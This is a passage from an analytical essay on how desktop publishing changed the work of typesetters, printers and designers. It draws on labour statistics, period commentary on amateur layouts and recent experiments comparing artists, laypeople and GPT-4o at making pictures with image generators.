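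Strippers, who assembled the film negatives, moved to computers a decade later than typesetters. For *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry*, Lewis (1997) interviewed 48 people in the spring of 1995, mostly at six printing firms in the American Midwest that were making this change. Two of the six had unions. One, a catalogue printer with 700 workers, retrained its strippers in order of seniority, because a manager thought it would be a tragedy to be left with 55-year-olds who had nothing to do. The other, with 105 workers, dismissed many of its strippers and hired younger people who were used to computers. Its shop steward said the union used to run its own printing schools, with senior members as teachers, but could not keep up with the variety of software.

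The change was hard even for some who kept their jobs. A stripper at the catalogue firm, whom Lewis calls Samson, described the retraining as "pretty much hell there for a good six months". Samson missed fixing mistakes by hand and felt helpless when the computer produced the wrong result. A colleague, Pete, enjoyed solving new problems every day. Dave, a stripper at the firm that had made the dismissals, spent much of the time repairing faulty computer output, which was sometimes cheaper than running the job again. Dave was taking classes in page-layout software but expected to start again at the bottom, with years of experience counting only as "supplemental help".

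One remark in these interviews supports the optimists. The supervisor of the catalogue firm's new computer department, who had once worked with film, said it was easier to teach computers to a printer than printing to a computer user. Managers at the other firm also wanted their older workers' knowledge, and paired some of them with the new recruits. If experienced printers had a lasting advantage, it was knowing what a good page needed, which today's art directors also claim as their strength. But the firms needed only some of these printers. At a third company, which had no union and had switched almost entirely to computers, many of the staff were college graduates who had started as interns. Lewis studied only six firms, chosen because they were at different stages of the change, so the interviews can't show how often each of these outcomes occurred.

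### Counting designers and typesetters

National figures don't settle how many people lost and gained, because the official categories kept changing along with the work. Every American census of the twentieth century classified occupations differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Typesetters and Compositors* places people who set type by hand or machine among printing machine operators, in the same broad group as factory assemblers. Desktop publishers, who do much the same work on a computer, count as office and administrative support, while designers count as professionals. Someone who composed pages throughout a long career could therefore appear in the statistics first as a machine operator, then as an office worker, and finally as a professional.

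Statisticians can reassign old records to new categories, but this only partly solves the problem. The Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* does this for the whole labour force. The number of chief executives rises from 495,004 to 1,126,479 in ten years, while the labour force grows by 11.5 per cent. An increase that large seems unlikely to be real. Figures for typesetting need at least as much caution, because it was a small occupation whose members were changing job titles as they learned new software.

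In *The Automation Paradox*, first published in *The Atlantic* in January 2016, Bessen charts typographers and graphic designers together and concludes that typographers lost jobs as designers took over their work. The chart can't show how many of the new design jobs came from that takeover and how many from new customers.

The number of designers was already growing quickly before 1985, which makes the optimists' account harder to sustain. Leon (1982), in *Occupational winners and losers*, used the government's household survey to find the fastest-growing American occupations of the 1970s, and designers were among the top twenty. Their number rose from 110,000 in 1972 to 193,000 in 1980, an increase of 75.5 per cent, or about 7 per cent a year. Total employment grew by 19.1 per cent, or about 2 per cent a year. The category covers all kinds of designers, most of whom worked for manufacturers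 in 1972, so graphic designers were only part of it. But growth was strongest in professional and business services, where one would expect to find studios that work for clients.

All of this happened before the Macintosh, so desktop publishing did not cause it. If design was already growing more than three times as fast as the workforce, growth after 1985 might only have continued an existing trend. Adobe Design's cheerful account of desktop publishing does not address how many designers there would have been without the software. A fair test would compare the growth of graphic design before and after 1985 with that of similar professions the software did not affect, but the category used for the 1970s is too broad for a clean comparison.

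### The short life of the desktop publisher

For a time, page-layout software seemed to have created a new occupation. Firms hired people to operate it, and the 2000 revision of the official occupational classification gave these "desktop publishers" their own category. Around the turn of the century, government forecasters ranked desktop publishing among the country's fastest-growing occupations.

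By 2025, only 4,600 Americans worked as desktop publishers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Desktop Publishers* (August 2026). About a third worked for publishers, broadcasters and other content providers, and a fifth worked for themselves. Their duties are largely those of the old typesetter and compositor. They bring text and pictures into a layout, adjust type sizes and spacing, make corrections, and send the finished files to print. They typically need a two-year associate's degree and about a month of on-the-job training, whereas the compositor at *The New York Times* had served a six-year apprenticeship.

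Despite the shorter training, the median desktop publisher earned $55,290 in May 2025, 8 per cent more than the median American worker. The median graphic designer earned $62,960, and employers typically expect designers to have a bachelor's degree. These figures exclude the self-employed, and the few remaining desktop publishers may be unusually experienced, so their 2025 pay is a poor guide to what the job paid when it was common.

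The Bureau expects the number to fall by another 14 per cent by 2035, to about 4,000, while employment across all occupations grows by 3 per cent. It attributes the fall to graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly doing the layout themselves, and to organisations publishing electronically much of what they used to print. The first of these changes repeats what happened to typesetters. In the 1990s an employer might need a specialist to run the layout program, but once designers and editors could all use it, a separate operator was one more person who needed corrections explained. People who now sell their skill at writing prompts may face the same problem if knowing how to operate the software is all that sets them apart, because they can make a living from it only while other people find it difficult.

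### Jobs and pay in occupations that used computers

Typesetting could have been an unusual case, so it helps to compare it with other occupations. In *The Automation Paradox*, Bessen followed 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013, combining census counts of workers with surveys that asked people whether they used a computer at work. He found that employment grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster in occupations with above-average computer use than in the rest.

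That advantage came largely at other workers' expense. In his 2016 analysis, an occupation in which 42 per cent of workers used computers, the average share, grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than one in which nobody did, after allowing for jobs that were easy to move abroad. But an occupation grew more slowly when other occupations in its industry used computers more. Subtracting that effect left a net gain of 0.45 per cent a year. The losses fell mainly on badly paid occupations, where computer use was associated with a net loss of 0.43 per cent a year. Only 17 per cent of workers in these occupations used computers, compared with 70 per cent in the best-paid quarter.

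Bessen acknowledges that these are associations. Employers may have bought computers first for occupations that were already growing, as design was in the 1970s. He checked for this using how much of the day people in each occupation spend sitting down, and got similar results. Sitting makes a computer more practical but has no obvious effect on hiring. Reverse causation is therefore less likely to explain the general pattern, though it could still explain what happened in a particular occupation.

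Bessen summarises the pattern as workers with computers taking work from workers without them. This doesn't describe typesetters well, because many of them had computers first. The poet Karen Brodine, who earned a living as a typesetter from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, programmed page layouts on a computer before the Macintosh existed. Typesetters like her had computer skills, but they lost out because the people who decided what a page should look like could now produce it themselves. Professionals may need to learn image generators, but the precedent is discouraging, since typesetters who had learned their tools still lost the work.

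The pay gap between high earners and the median worker also grew faster within occupations that used computers more. Bessen measured high earners' pay at the 90th percentile, the level that exceeds the pay of nine-tenths of workers in the occupation. He calculated that this pattern could account for about 45 per cent of the growth in the same gap across the whole American workforce between 1990 and 2013, and about 38 per cent of the growth in the gap between the median and the lowest-paid tenth. His model predicts that pay will become more unequal within an occupation when only some workers find a difficult new tool worth learning.

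In a 2014 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, he wrote that pay had risen strongly for the top tenth of designers but not for the average one. If so, the optimists and the pessimists could each point to real designers as evidence. The claim fits his broader results, but they don't confirm it, since they describe hundreds of occupations together. During the 1980s, when desktop publishing arrived, greater computer use went with a slightly narrower pay gap between the top tenth and the middle. The gap widened only after 1990. If designers followed the general pattern, the web is a more likely cause of their unequal pay than PageMaker.

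Bessen also tested whether technology had created "superstars", a few people at the top who can serve a huge market once copying becomes cheap. His narrower list of occupations where this might happen included designers, actors, athletes, dentists and chief executives. Pay was only slightly more unequal in this group, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. So the typical designer's disappointing pay probably doesn't come from a few famous names taking all the work, though results for such a mixed group are only rough evidence about designers.

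Bessen's samples and the Bureau's pay figures both exclude the self-employed. Some of the best-paid art directors own their studios, and some of the worst-paid designers take £50 commissions between other jobs, so leaving out both groups could make the profession look more equal than it is. The figure of $62,960 shows only that the median employed designer earned about a quarter more than the median American worker in 2025. A proper test of Bessen's claim would trace the pay of both the median and the top tenth of graphic designers back to the 1980s, with the self-employed included.

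### Other reasons for the growth in design work

Even a perfect count of designers would not isolate the effect of desktop publishing, because the demand for design was changing for other reasons. Companies spent more on advertising and on a consistent visual identity, and from the mid-1990s they also needed websites. Desktop publishing had helped prepare designers for web work by getting them used to composing on a screen, but it did not create the web. Counting a designer who spent 2005 making web pages for a bank shows growth in the profession, but very little about whether cheap typesetting made people order more brochures.

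Print itself was also declining. Around 2010, the trade publication WhatTheyThink's *How Printing Industry Employment Has Changed Since 2000* reported that American printing had lost about 300,000 jobs since December 2000, or more than 37 per cent of the total. Advertising agencies, design firms and publishers together added a similar number for a time, but many of those jobs would have been in sales, editing or management rather than design, and the growth had already begun to reverse. Between 2000 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment fell by 79 per cent at newspaper publishers and by more than 60 per cent at periodical publishers and in direct-mail advertising. Much of the typesetters' old work would have disappeared by now even if designers had never used PageMaker.

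The web therefore distorts the comparison, since it added to designers' work and took away work that typesetters might have kept. Desktop publishing does not explain the whole rise in design jobs or the whole fall in typesetting. Estimating the price elasticity of demand would require the number of pages that customers ordered before and after the price of composing a page fell. Occupational statistics count workers rather than pages, and by the 1990s many of the people making pages were secretaries, teachers and club treasurers, whose job titles did not reflect that work.

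## What printers and designers said about amateur desktop publishing

Printers' and designers' opinions of the pages that secretaries and club treasurers were making bear on two premises of the hopeful argument: that most amateur work is poor, and that buyers notice and pay for something better. Some of these observers wrote between 1987 and about 1994, while the change was happening. Others looked back from 2006 or later, when they knew that graphic design had survived. That made it easy to remember the bad pages as having helped, so their accounts deserve less weight than the older documents.

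### The faults and why they harm reading

Typographers call the most famous fault the ransom note effect. According to Surf Wiki's *Ransom note effect*, it comes from using too many typefaces side by side, so that the page resembles a kidnapper's message made of letters cut from magazines. Christopher Ott, writing in the *Los Angeles Business Journal* around 2000, recalled people who had dozens of fonts, assumed they should use them all, and produced "crazed eye charts".

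Mixing typefaces makes a page harder to read because a change of typeface normally means something. Bold marks a heading, and italic marks a title or a stressed word. If the ninety-seat theatre's programme has the cast in one typeface, the interval in another and the bar prices in a third, the reader looks for reasons that don't exist.

The fullest description from the time is in *The Obscene Typography Machine*, an essay in the September/October 1989 issue of the American design magazine *Print*. The essayist had received a newsletter in which the space between the lines varied from column to column, because the beginner who made it had let the program adjust the spacing automatically to fill each column. Some columns of 10-point Times Roman had no extra space between the lines, and others beside them had about 25 points. With no extra space, the eye easily drops to the wrong line when returning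 from the right-hand margin. With 25 points, the lines look like separate items in a list.

The newsletter's columns were also justified, meaning the program widened the spaces between words until every line reached the right-hand margin. A normal word space in 10-point Times Roman is 2.5 points. If a line of five words falls 20 points short, the program adds 5 points to each of the four gaps, making them 7.5 points wide, three times the normal width. A typesetter would have hyphenated a word to fill the line, or chosen a wider column to spread the extra space over more gaps. The beginner's columns had "gaping holes" in every line, which break a sentence into fragments.

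The essayist was angriest about distorted letters. Horizontal strokes look heavier than equally thick vertical ones, so type designers thin them until the two look equal. When somebody stretches a Helvetica headline to make it tall and narrow, the horizontal strokes thicken and the vertical ones don't, which undoes the designer's correction. Readers can still read the headline, so the damage is mostly to its looks.

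Some faults hardly matter to readers. In *Versus*, a piece of advice for amateurs, Seemann (1989) conceded that people were printing "some really ugly material" on Apple's LaserWriter, and named straight quotation marks as an easy giveaway. A theatre manager deciding whether to hire a designer may never notice these marks, though a typographer spots them at once.

### Poor compared with what

The early documents support the second premise. In *Publish and be damned! Principle and practice of desktop publishing*, Reisenberger (1988) told a conference of translators in November 1987 that "monstrously hideous" work was appearing quite often. Reisenberger, who ran a translation company in Canterbury that had begun to offer desktop publishing, blamed operators without flair or training who tried to use every typeface and tool on the screen. But nobody seems to have counted the bad pages, and ugly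 pages attract more comment than dull ones. Ott mentioned people who realised they lacked the skill and kept to plain-looking documents.

Professional designers also made pages that other professionals hated. *The Obscene Typography Machine* includes experienced designers among the people who had gone "berserk over the new toy". A January 2019 essay in the journal Post45, on graphic design and deindustrialisation in the 1990s, describes the quarrel that followed. In 1993 the design journalist Steven Heller attacked the fragmented typography coming out of some American design schools in his article "Cult of the Ugly". The designer Andrew Blauvelt replied that Heller was only defending the profession's conventions. David Carson, a self-taught designer of music magazines, thought an article about the singer Bryan Ferry was so badly written that he printed all of it in a typeface made of symbols.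 Mainstream advertisers later adopted the fragmented style. If designers could not agree on which pages were ugly, it is hard to see how clients learned to recognise ugly pages from amateurs' mistakes.

Amateur pages did not always replace better ones. Reisenberger took up desktop publishing because typesetters kept spoiling the company's translations, for instance by using a Greek beta for the German letter ß. The translators knew less about type but could see that the word was wrong. *The Obscene Typography Machine*, despite its angry tone, calls the software a significant upgrade for thousands of organisations too poor to pay for design and typesetting, and gives church bulletins and school study guides as examples. Those pages took no work from designers, and a church was unlikely to look for a designer because its bulletin was clumsy.

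Amateurs also improved. Horvath wrote in *Desktop publishing matures*, an article for Indiana businesses, that by about 1994 the designers, typesetters and printers who had scoffed at the early output were having to learn the software themselves. Beginners could find plenty of advice. In December 1989, A.N.A.L.O.G. (1989), a magazine for Atari owners, quizzed readers on the best line length and whether text in capitals slows reading. Software companies published booklets on layout, and a guide now online as WAC Clearinghouse's *Desktop Publishing* used a 1997 student newsletter to teach novices page design.

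These guides suggest that many amateurs knew their pages were poor, which is half of the hopeful argument's third premise. But people who read a guide to layout were trying to do the job better themselves, and the argument holds only if they hired somebody.

### Printers who repaired customers' files

Printers saw the problem firsthand because they received the amateurs' files. In *A Profile in Print*, a look back at the trade, Seligman quotes Ted Robison on the secretaries and bookkeepers who started preparing their own artwork with no training in the software or design. Robison called it a nightmare and said that printers were spending "hundreds of unpaid hours" helping customers prepare artwork correctly. To recover lost margins, many printers then brought design and prepress staff (the people who get files ready for the press) in house and began to charge for the staff's time.

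In 1988, the theatre's manager might lay out a programme and take the disk to a printer who doesn't own one of the fonts. The printer's machine substitutes a wider font, so the lines break in new places and the director's note runs off the end of the last page. The shop then has to find the right font or reset the text. The first few times, the printer does this as a favour to keep the customer.

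Robison's account is a recollection in an undated article, which must have been written after Adobe bought Aldus in 1994 because it calls the program "Adobe PageMaker". But it fits a 1995 interview by Lewis, in which a film stripper named Dave was spending much of the working day on faulty computer files. That makes Robison's account the best evidence that amateur work led to paid professional work. In the earlier calculation, this means that r, the professional time that an amateur job eventually creates, was above zero.

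Still, it supports the third premise only weakly. The customers paid because the press could not print their files, which does not show that they noticed bad page design. The money also went to the printer's staff, who may not have included a trained designer.

The repairs replaced a larger source of income. Before desktop publishing, printers and typesetters had earned good money from camera work, paste-up, proofs and especially customers' changes of mind. According to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006), some older typographers would privately say that authors' alterations made up half their billings and were the most profitable part of the business. The column, also a recollection, reports that printers had still not made up for the loss of this high-margin work twenty years later.

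Customers found that they had taken on more work. John Robinson, who ran an Indiana company with 23 periodicals, mostly about crafts, told Horvath that "more and more of the work falls back on us" and that he sometimes wondered whether the company was saving money. His staff had used the software since 1986, and the company was still moving more of its production onto computers.

### Visual pollution and the case for amateurs

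Massimo Vignelli, a New York designer known for his subway map, made the most famous complaint. In *The Vignelli Canon* (2010), he called desktop publishing a disaster and "cultural pollution" because it let anyone who could type use any typeface and distort it. If all those people had been doctors, he joked, everybody would be dead.

Vignelli had said something similar in 1991, but with a different emphasis. In February and March of that year he held an exhibition in New York of work in only four typefaces: Garamond, Bodoni, Century and Helvetica. Its poster, which Google Arts & Culture reproduces, announced "a new level of visual pollution threatening our culture" and blamed the spread of typefaces and the manipulation of type. It did not mention amateurs. That year he also debated the subject with Ed Benguiat, a professional type designer, in an exchange that Julie Lasky later annotated.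 Print's *Massimo Vignelli*, a tribute after his death, recalls that in 1991 he called *Emigre*, a magazine that pioneered design on the Macintosh, "garbage". So in 1991 he was criticizing other designers at least as much as amateurs, and his later version overstates how much amateurs mattered to him then.

The joke about doctors also weakens his argument. A bad doctor's patients find out, and the law keeps untrained people from practising. But readers of an ugly newsletter still learn the date of the jumble sale, and its maker may never realise it was ugly.

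Ellen Lupton, a curator at the Cooper-Hewitt design museum in New York and a teacher of graphic design, wanted the public to have design tools. She and her students wrote *D.I.Y.: Design It Yourself* for "absolutely anyone". In *Speaking Graphically with Ellen Lupton* (Metropolis, 2006), she said that people who talk about the democratisation of design usually mean better things to buy, whereas she meant making things. Designers had feared that "secretaries with Times Roman" would take over and kill the field, she said, but "the opposite happened". In her view, choosing fonts for themselves had helped people see and understand graphic design.

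Ellen Lupton, who had written a book on the subject, recalled that many of her colleagues disliked amateur design. In Huffington Post's *Curator Ellen Lupton* (2011), she gave their reasoning as "if anyone can design a business card, design is no longer anything". The article claims that the movement ended up benefiting professionals and describes a community of amateurs who revere them, but it gives no figures.

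Her explanation differs from the usual optimistic one. She says people came to appreciate designers by using type themselves, whether or not the results were bad. Someone who has spent an evening trying to fit a wedding invitation onto a card may well admire a good one more, but won't necessarily pay a designer for the next one.

Michael Bierut, a well-known New York designer, was gloomier. In a post that the journalist Postrel quotes at length in *The DIY Threat*, he listed things only designers had once known, such as font names, typesetters' phone numbers and the formula for working out how much space a manuscript would fill. People no longer needed that knowledge, he wrote, and "our craft is now a commodity". Some designers wanted a licence that would distinguish them from dabblers. Postrel told them to relax, because do-it-yourself design was no long-term threat to good professional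 work. The summary of Print's *Your Design Here* (2007) also advises, "Don't panic".

### What became of the flyers and menus

The two main accounts of what desktop publishing did to designers agree that the profession survived. In the first, bad pages, or the experience of making them, taught clients what designers were worth. The second comes from Janne Moren, in a comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). Moren wrote that flyers, restaurant menus, wedding invitations and price lists had been "bread and butter work for most designers", and that with desktop publishing a large fraction of them lost their main source of income to "computer assisted unskilled labor". Moren thinks the field still thrives but that this simple work is "gone forever".

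The two accounts differ on what happens when a café owner makes a menu on a home computer. In the first, the owner sees that the menu looks amateurish, or loses customers, and hires a designer. In the second, the owner keeps making menus, and the designer who used to make them finds work with a bank. The number of designers could rise in either case.

Moren's account is also from memory, and it is imprecise. Moren dates the change to 20 to 25 years before 2023, or about 1998 to 2003, more than a decade after PageMaker appeared. Small businesses may have taken that long to get suitable computers and printers, or Moren may have misremembered. Moren also gives no figure to support "a large fraction".

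Documents from the time show similar work moving away from specialists, though few of them concern menus. Reisenberger's translation company produced the brochure and application form for the 1987 conference, and showed the audience an engine manual and a Christmas card as typical of its work. Clients who already believed in desktop publishing were not promising customers for translators who hoped to sell it, because those clients were probably setting up their own departments, as Volvo and Jaguar were. High-street printing chains were also entering the business.

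Carney, who taught at the University of Windsor in Canada, wrote in *Desktop Publishing*, around 1990, that large corporations benefited most. Carney estimated that a central in-house unit saved an organisation more than 60 per cent of its publishing costs. That figure may be unreliable, since Reisenberger had found the claims about savings "wildly conflicting" and hard facts scarce. Carney also thought that good results required someone who had a trained printer's skills or was prepared to learn them, and that teams did most in-house work because few people are good at both typography and graphics.

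This supports the hopeful argument a little, because a company that set up such a team was paying for skill, and some of its members may have been salaried designers. But the freelancer who used to lay out the company's price list still lost the job.

Cheaper pages also created work that nobody had commissioned before. Reisenberger said that desktop publishing had largely opened "an entirely new market", partly because it made previously uneconomic material worth publishing. The fourth premise depends on this kind of response to price, but Reisenberger was selling the service, and the new work in this case went to a translation company.

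### Whether bad pages brought in clients

None of these writers names a client who made a page, saw that it was bad and then hired a designer. The printers come closest, but their customers were paying for files that would print. The others report that amateurs made poor pages and that designers prospered, but they don't explicitly connect the two.

Where the sources explain how designers won commissions, amateurs play no part. CreativePro's column describes clients who auditioned several designers for a campaign and preferred those with nearly finished-looking mock-ups to those with marker sketches. The computer made those mock-ups quick to produce, so the winners beat designers who hadn't yet adopted it. The column also reports that there were more creative businesses and freelancers than before, but again gives no numbers.

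The people who built the software knew little more about how many people worked in graphic arts. In the transcript of the Computer History Museum's *Desktop Publishing Pioneer Meeting* (2017), John Warnock of Adobe estimates that the United States had about 275,000 graphic artists in 1983. The industry analyst Jonathan Seybold thinks the number is likely but can't recall anyone verifying it. When John Shoch asks whether fewer people than that now make a living from the work, an unidentified speaker answers that a lot more do. Shoch accepts this, and the conversation turns to artificial intelligence.

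Designers did not behave as if clients had learned to see the difference between amateur and professional work. McVarish's *Inflection Point* summarises Blauvelt's argument that once non-professionals had the tools, the profession needed "a new story about the value of design", and found it in ideas instead of production. The profession would have had less need of a story if clients had already seen the difference. Bierut was president of AIGA, the American designers' association, for three years around the turn of the century, when amateurs had been using page-layout software for well over a decade. He wrote that throughout his presidency the members' first priority was to prove the value of design to the public, and to business in particular.

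## Experiments comparing amateurs and professionals using image generators

People who watched desktop publishing arrive recorded many opinions about amateur pages but hardly any measurements. Image generators are easier to test, because researchers can give a trained and an untrained person the same program and task and compare the pictures, as several have done since 2022. Their results bear on the second premise of the hopeful argument, that most untrained people lack the judgement to direct, choose and correct. Other researchers have shown the public generated advertisements, which bears on the third premise, that buyers notice weak work.

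### Artists and laypeople with the same program

For *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 professional visual artists, with 22 years of experience on average, and 49 people with no work experience in visual art. Nearly all the artists had a master's degree or a doctorate. Because highly educated people may write better prompts regardless of what they know about pictures, the researchers chose laypeople with similar education. They also matched the groups on whether English was their first language.

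Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. In the copying task, participants looked at a reference picture and had two minutes to write a prompt of at most 30 words that would reproduce it as closely as possible. The program generated four images, and participants had 30 seconds to pick the best.

After four rounds of copying, participants did four rounds of what the researchers called the creative task, in which they tried to make a picture as different as possible from the reference. The researchers locked the opening words of the prompt to stop people from typing something unrelated. If the reference showed a grey Mini Cooper in a car park, the prompt had to begin with "a photo of a grey Mini Cooper", and participants could change the picture only through the words they added after that. One hid the penguin they had been given in a box, and another turned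 a medieval castle into a tattoo.

A program called CLIP then scored how similar each picture was to its reference, with 1 meaning identical. Artists' copies scored about 0.90 and laypeople's about 0.03 lower. In the creative task, where a lower score was better, laypeople's pictures scored about 0.02 higher than artists'. The margin of error on that difference ran from 0.002 to 0.04, so the artists' advantage was barely distinguishable from zero.

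These gaps are small, but they can change who wins because most participants' scores were close together. Judging by the reported spread of scores, a randomly chosen artist would beat a randomly chosen layperson roughly seven times in ten at copying and six times in ten at the creative task, so training helped, but many laypeople still outscored artists.

Experience with AI made no reliable difference. Naming a style or setting a scene helped, and artists named styles more often. Some of the artists' advantage may have come from effort, though. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, and 22 per cent of the artists turned down the €3.75 fee because they wanted to take part anyway, whereas the laypeople came from a website that pays people to do studies.

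The artists were no better at curation, but the test was unlikely to detect a difference. The four versions came from the same prompt and had an average similarity of 0.93 in the copying task, so they resembled one another more than a typical copy resembled its original. An art director may have to choose between images as different as an axe in an umbrella stand and a spray of cherry blossom, and the experiment did not test that kind of choice.

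Eisenmann and colleagues revised their paper without changing the main estimates. In the January 2025 draft, they described the artists' pictures as more creative. In the revised text, they describe the artists' ideas as more "divergent", a narrower claim that fits the measurement better. The project page *Generative AI & Art* lists the paper as published in 2026 in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction*.

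### What a similarity score misses

CLIP turns a picture into a long list of numbers. Its makers trained it on pictures with captions, so pictures of similar things in similar styles get similar lists. If the two lists are a and b, the score is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction counts. The score can in theory fall to −1, but even artists trying to get as far from the reference as possible scored about 0.82, partly because of the locked opening words.

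Suppose somebody tries to copy the ninety-seat theatre's poster, and the generator puts an umbrella where the axe should be. The score would probably stay high because the hall, the stand and the colours all match, but the joke would be lost. A quick pen sketch of an axe among umbrellas would probably score lower and still be funny. An art director cares a great deal about a few details and hardly at all about others, and the score doesn't account for that difference.

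*TASTE* (2026), a collection of designers' judgements on generated graphics, began with interviews of professional designers about how they assess work. The designers considered mood, visual hierarchy (what the eye reaches first), colours and typography separately, whereas a single similarity score combines them. In Eisenmann and colleagues' creative task, the score also rewards distance from the reference whether or not the result is good, although they checked that prompts filled with random words usually scored worse than real attempts.

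### Working to a brief

Experiments with human judges avoid some of these problems. An early one, *Communication in Human–AI Co-Creation* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), asked ten artists and ten non-artists to make an oil painting on the theme "sweet home" with Midjourney. The two groups worked differently and had different attitudes to AI, but 42 judges with artistic backgrounds saw little difference in the results that they could trace to the makers' experience. The researchers banned the names of artists and art movements from the prompts, which kept out borrowed styles but also took away some of the vocabulary that artists could have used.

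*Algorithmic Creativity* (Canossa, Berger and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter brief than "Sweet home", a theme that almost any pleasant picture satisfies. The brief, which the commercial studio Mood Visuals gives to job applicants, asks for a Brutalist medieval castle in disarray. Brutalism is a twentieth-century style of heavy, bare concrete, so applicants have to know the term and work out how to apply it to a medieval castle. Twenty-five students from a technical university and a design academy had half an hour with Midjourney, and each submitted their best picture. Three of the studio's artists, who did not know who had made which picture, rated each one from one to five for visual appeal and for how well it met the brief.

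Students with more visual training made pictures that fit the brief better but were no more appealing. Knowledge of AI and practice at prompting made no clear difference to either rating. This makes sense if the generator makes the pictures attractive but leaves the person to notice when one doesn't fit the brief, such as a Gothic castle when the brief called for a different one.

The game scholar Jesper Juul, one of the researchers, writes in *Do Visual Designers Generate Better AI Pictures?* that students with visual skills were "much better" at fulfilling the task, while AI lets everyone create appealing images. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The correlation between visual training and meeting the brief was 0.35, so training accounted for about an eighth of the variation. The researchers also tested three kinds of knowledge against three outcomes, and with nine tests, luck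 alone would produce at least one result this strong about 8 per cent of the time. The ratings also give little support to the claim that everyone can make appealing images. The studio's artists found trained and untrained students' pictures about equally appealing, with an overall average of 2.45 out of five.

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports two larger experiments with more realistic briefs. In the first, 192 students, 84 of them studying design, made a poster promoting a small rural county in south-east China. They spent about ten minutes coming up with ideas and 27 minutes finishing one. The researchers randomly assigned them to use an image generator for the ideas, the finishing, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work for novelty, relevance to its purpose and complexity.

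At the ideas stage, the generator helped everyone, and the design students gained about as much as the others. Novelty rose by 76 per cent and relevance by 24 per cent. As in the castle study, the software did least to improve how well the work fitted its purpose.

The generator seemed to affect the two groups differently at the finishing stage. Students from other subjects who received it only at that stage improved their posters by between half a point and one point more, on seven-point scales, than similar students without it. Design students showed no clear gain and took 57 per cent longer, about twelve extra minutes. The researchers concluded that beginners benefit from generators at this stage and experts do not. But the difference between the two groups' gains was statistically significant only for complexity, which is not clearly an advantage in a poster that people have to read from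 across a road. Beginners who had already used the generator for their ideas got no clear further benefit from keeping it.

The second experiment involved 120 working designers, who used Midjourney V6.1 in a real competition to advertise a farm product from a poor region. Those who used it for ideas scored more than two points higher on all three scales at the idea stage. Their lead in novelty shrank to about 1.6 points during finishing because designers who had started without the generator improved more. Designers who used it only for finishing took about 15 minutes longer, again without a clear improvement.

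The researchers attribute the delay to habit, arguing that a generator disrupts experienced designers' settled way of finishing a piece. As evidence, they note that designers who used the generator for finishing made about 16 changes to their work, compared with 13 for those without it. But designers who saw more faults in a generated picture would also make more changes, so the count doesn't show whether the extra changes came from habit or care. The delay has probably shrunk since these experiments, because the 2026 generators are much better at small corrections.

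### Whether drawing skill carries over

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student illustrators in China to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone drew the first without AI. For the second, 168 of them could use an image generator called Tiamat, and the other 51 again worked without one. The researchers recorded the work and had experts score it at 15-minute intervals.

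Illustrators using the generator reached in 15 minutes the quality that had taken them an hour by hand. After that the pictures barely improved, and many people stopped after about an hour. Among those who worked for the full 150 minutes, the generator made no clear difference to the final quality. On average, access to the generator cut working time by 24 minutes, but the gain in quality was too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of the illustrators who used it did worse than they had by hand, and most of them had spent less time on the work.

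In the group without AI, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43. Among those who used the generator, the correlation was only 0.13. The researchers suggest that the generator makes drawing technique matter less and ideas matter more, which fits the comparison between illustrators and taxi drivers who no longer need to know the streets. However, the generator users drew one picture by hand and made the other with software, so the low correlation shows only that drawing skill did not predict skill with the generator. Some illustrators could still be consistently better with it than others, and testing this would require each person to make two pictures with the software.

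### What short tasks leave out

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and in all of them the researchers had already decided what the picture was for. In the copying task, the reference picture also determined the subject, composition and mood, so the art direction was done before the participants started.

Making the theatre's poster involves a lot of work that none of the participants had to do, such as finding out that the regulars are retired, explaining to a sponsor why its logo can't be bigger, making five more posters that look as though they come from the same theatre, and changing the cast list after an actor drops out. If training helps mainly with such work, these experiments understate the value of professionals.

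These experiments may also understate what amateurs can do. A person who has never used the software and has two minutes to write 30 words is a poor stand-in for a theatre manager who makes a poster every two months. The manager has time to learn what works and can keep the prompt from the best poster.

### When software writes the prompt

Eisenmann and colleagues also gave both tasks to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, which can process images. It received each reference picture with much the same instructions as the participants and wrote ten prompts per picture, which the researchers fed into the same generator. At copying, GPT-4o matched the artists and beat the laypeople by 0.04. In the creative task, its pictures were on average 0.05 further from the reference than the artists' and 0.07 further than the laypeople's. A person still produced the best single result in each task.

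GPT-4o's lead over the artists was larger than the artists' lead over the laypeople. Part of its lead may have come from writing longer prompts, which tended to score better. The researchers told it to use its full allowance of words, so its prompts averaged 201 characters, compared with 116 for artists and 103 for laypeople. Its pictures were also less varied than the artists'. It used the word "vibrant" in 48 of its 80 prompts and often set scenes underwater.

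This weakens the second premise more than the narrow gap between artists and laypeople does. Professionals may do better partly because they know how to word a prompt, but an amateur can now get that wording from a chatbot. Researchers are also trying to automate the conversation that comes before the prompt. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a test, with 128 online participants, of software that helps people work out what they want.

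GPT-4o did have a clear goal, however, because the researchers told it to match the picture or move away from it. A design brief sets out what a picture should achieve but leaves open what it should look like. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six generators on 403 such briefs, which they wrote with a language model's help, based on award-winning designs. One brief was for a poster inviting people to a mass swim in Vienna's Danube Canal and making clear that swimmers need a ticket. Each generator made one picture per brief, with no person writing prompts or selecting results. The language model then scored the generated pictures and the award-winning originals without being told which were which.

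On the 100 poster briefs, all six generators scored higher than the winning posters on visual organisation, which covers layout, contrast and guiding the eye, but lower on originality, with scores between 6.2 and 7.1 out of ten against the winners' 7.7. All six also scored lower than the winners on originality across the other 303 briefs, which included packaging, books and advertising.

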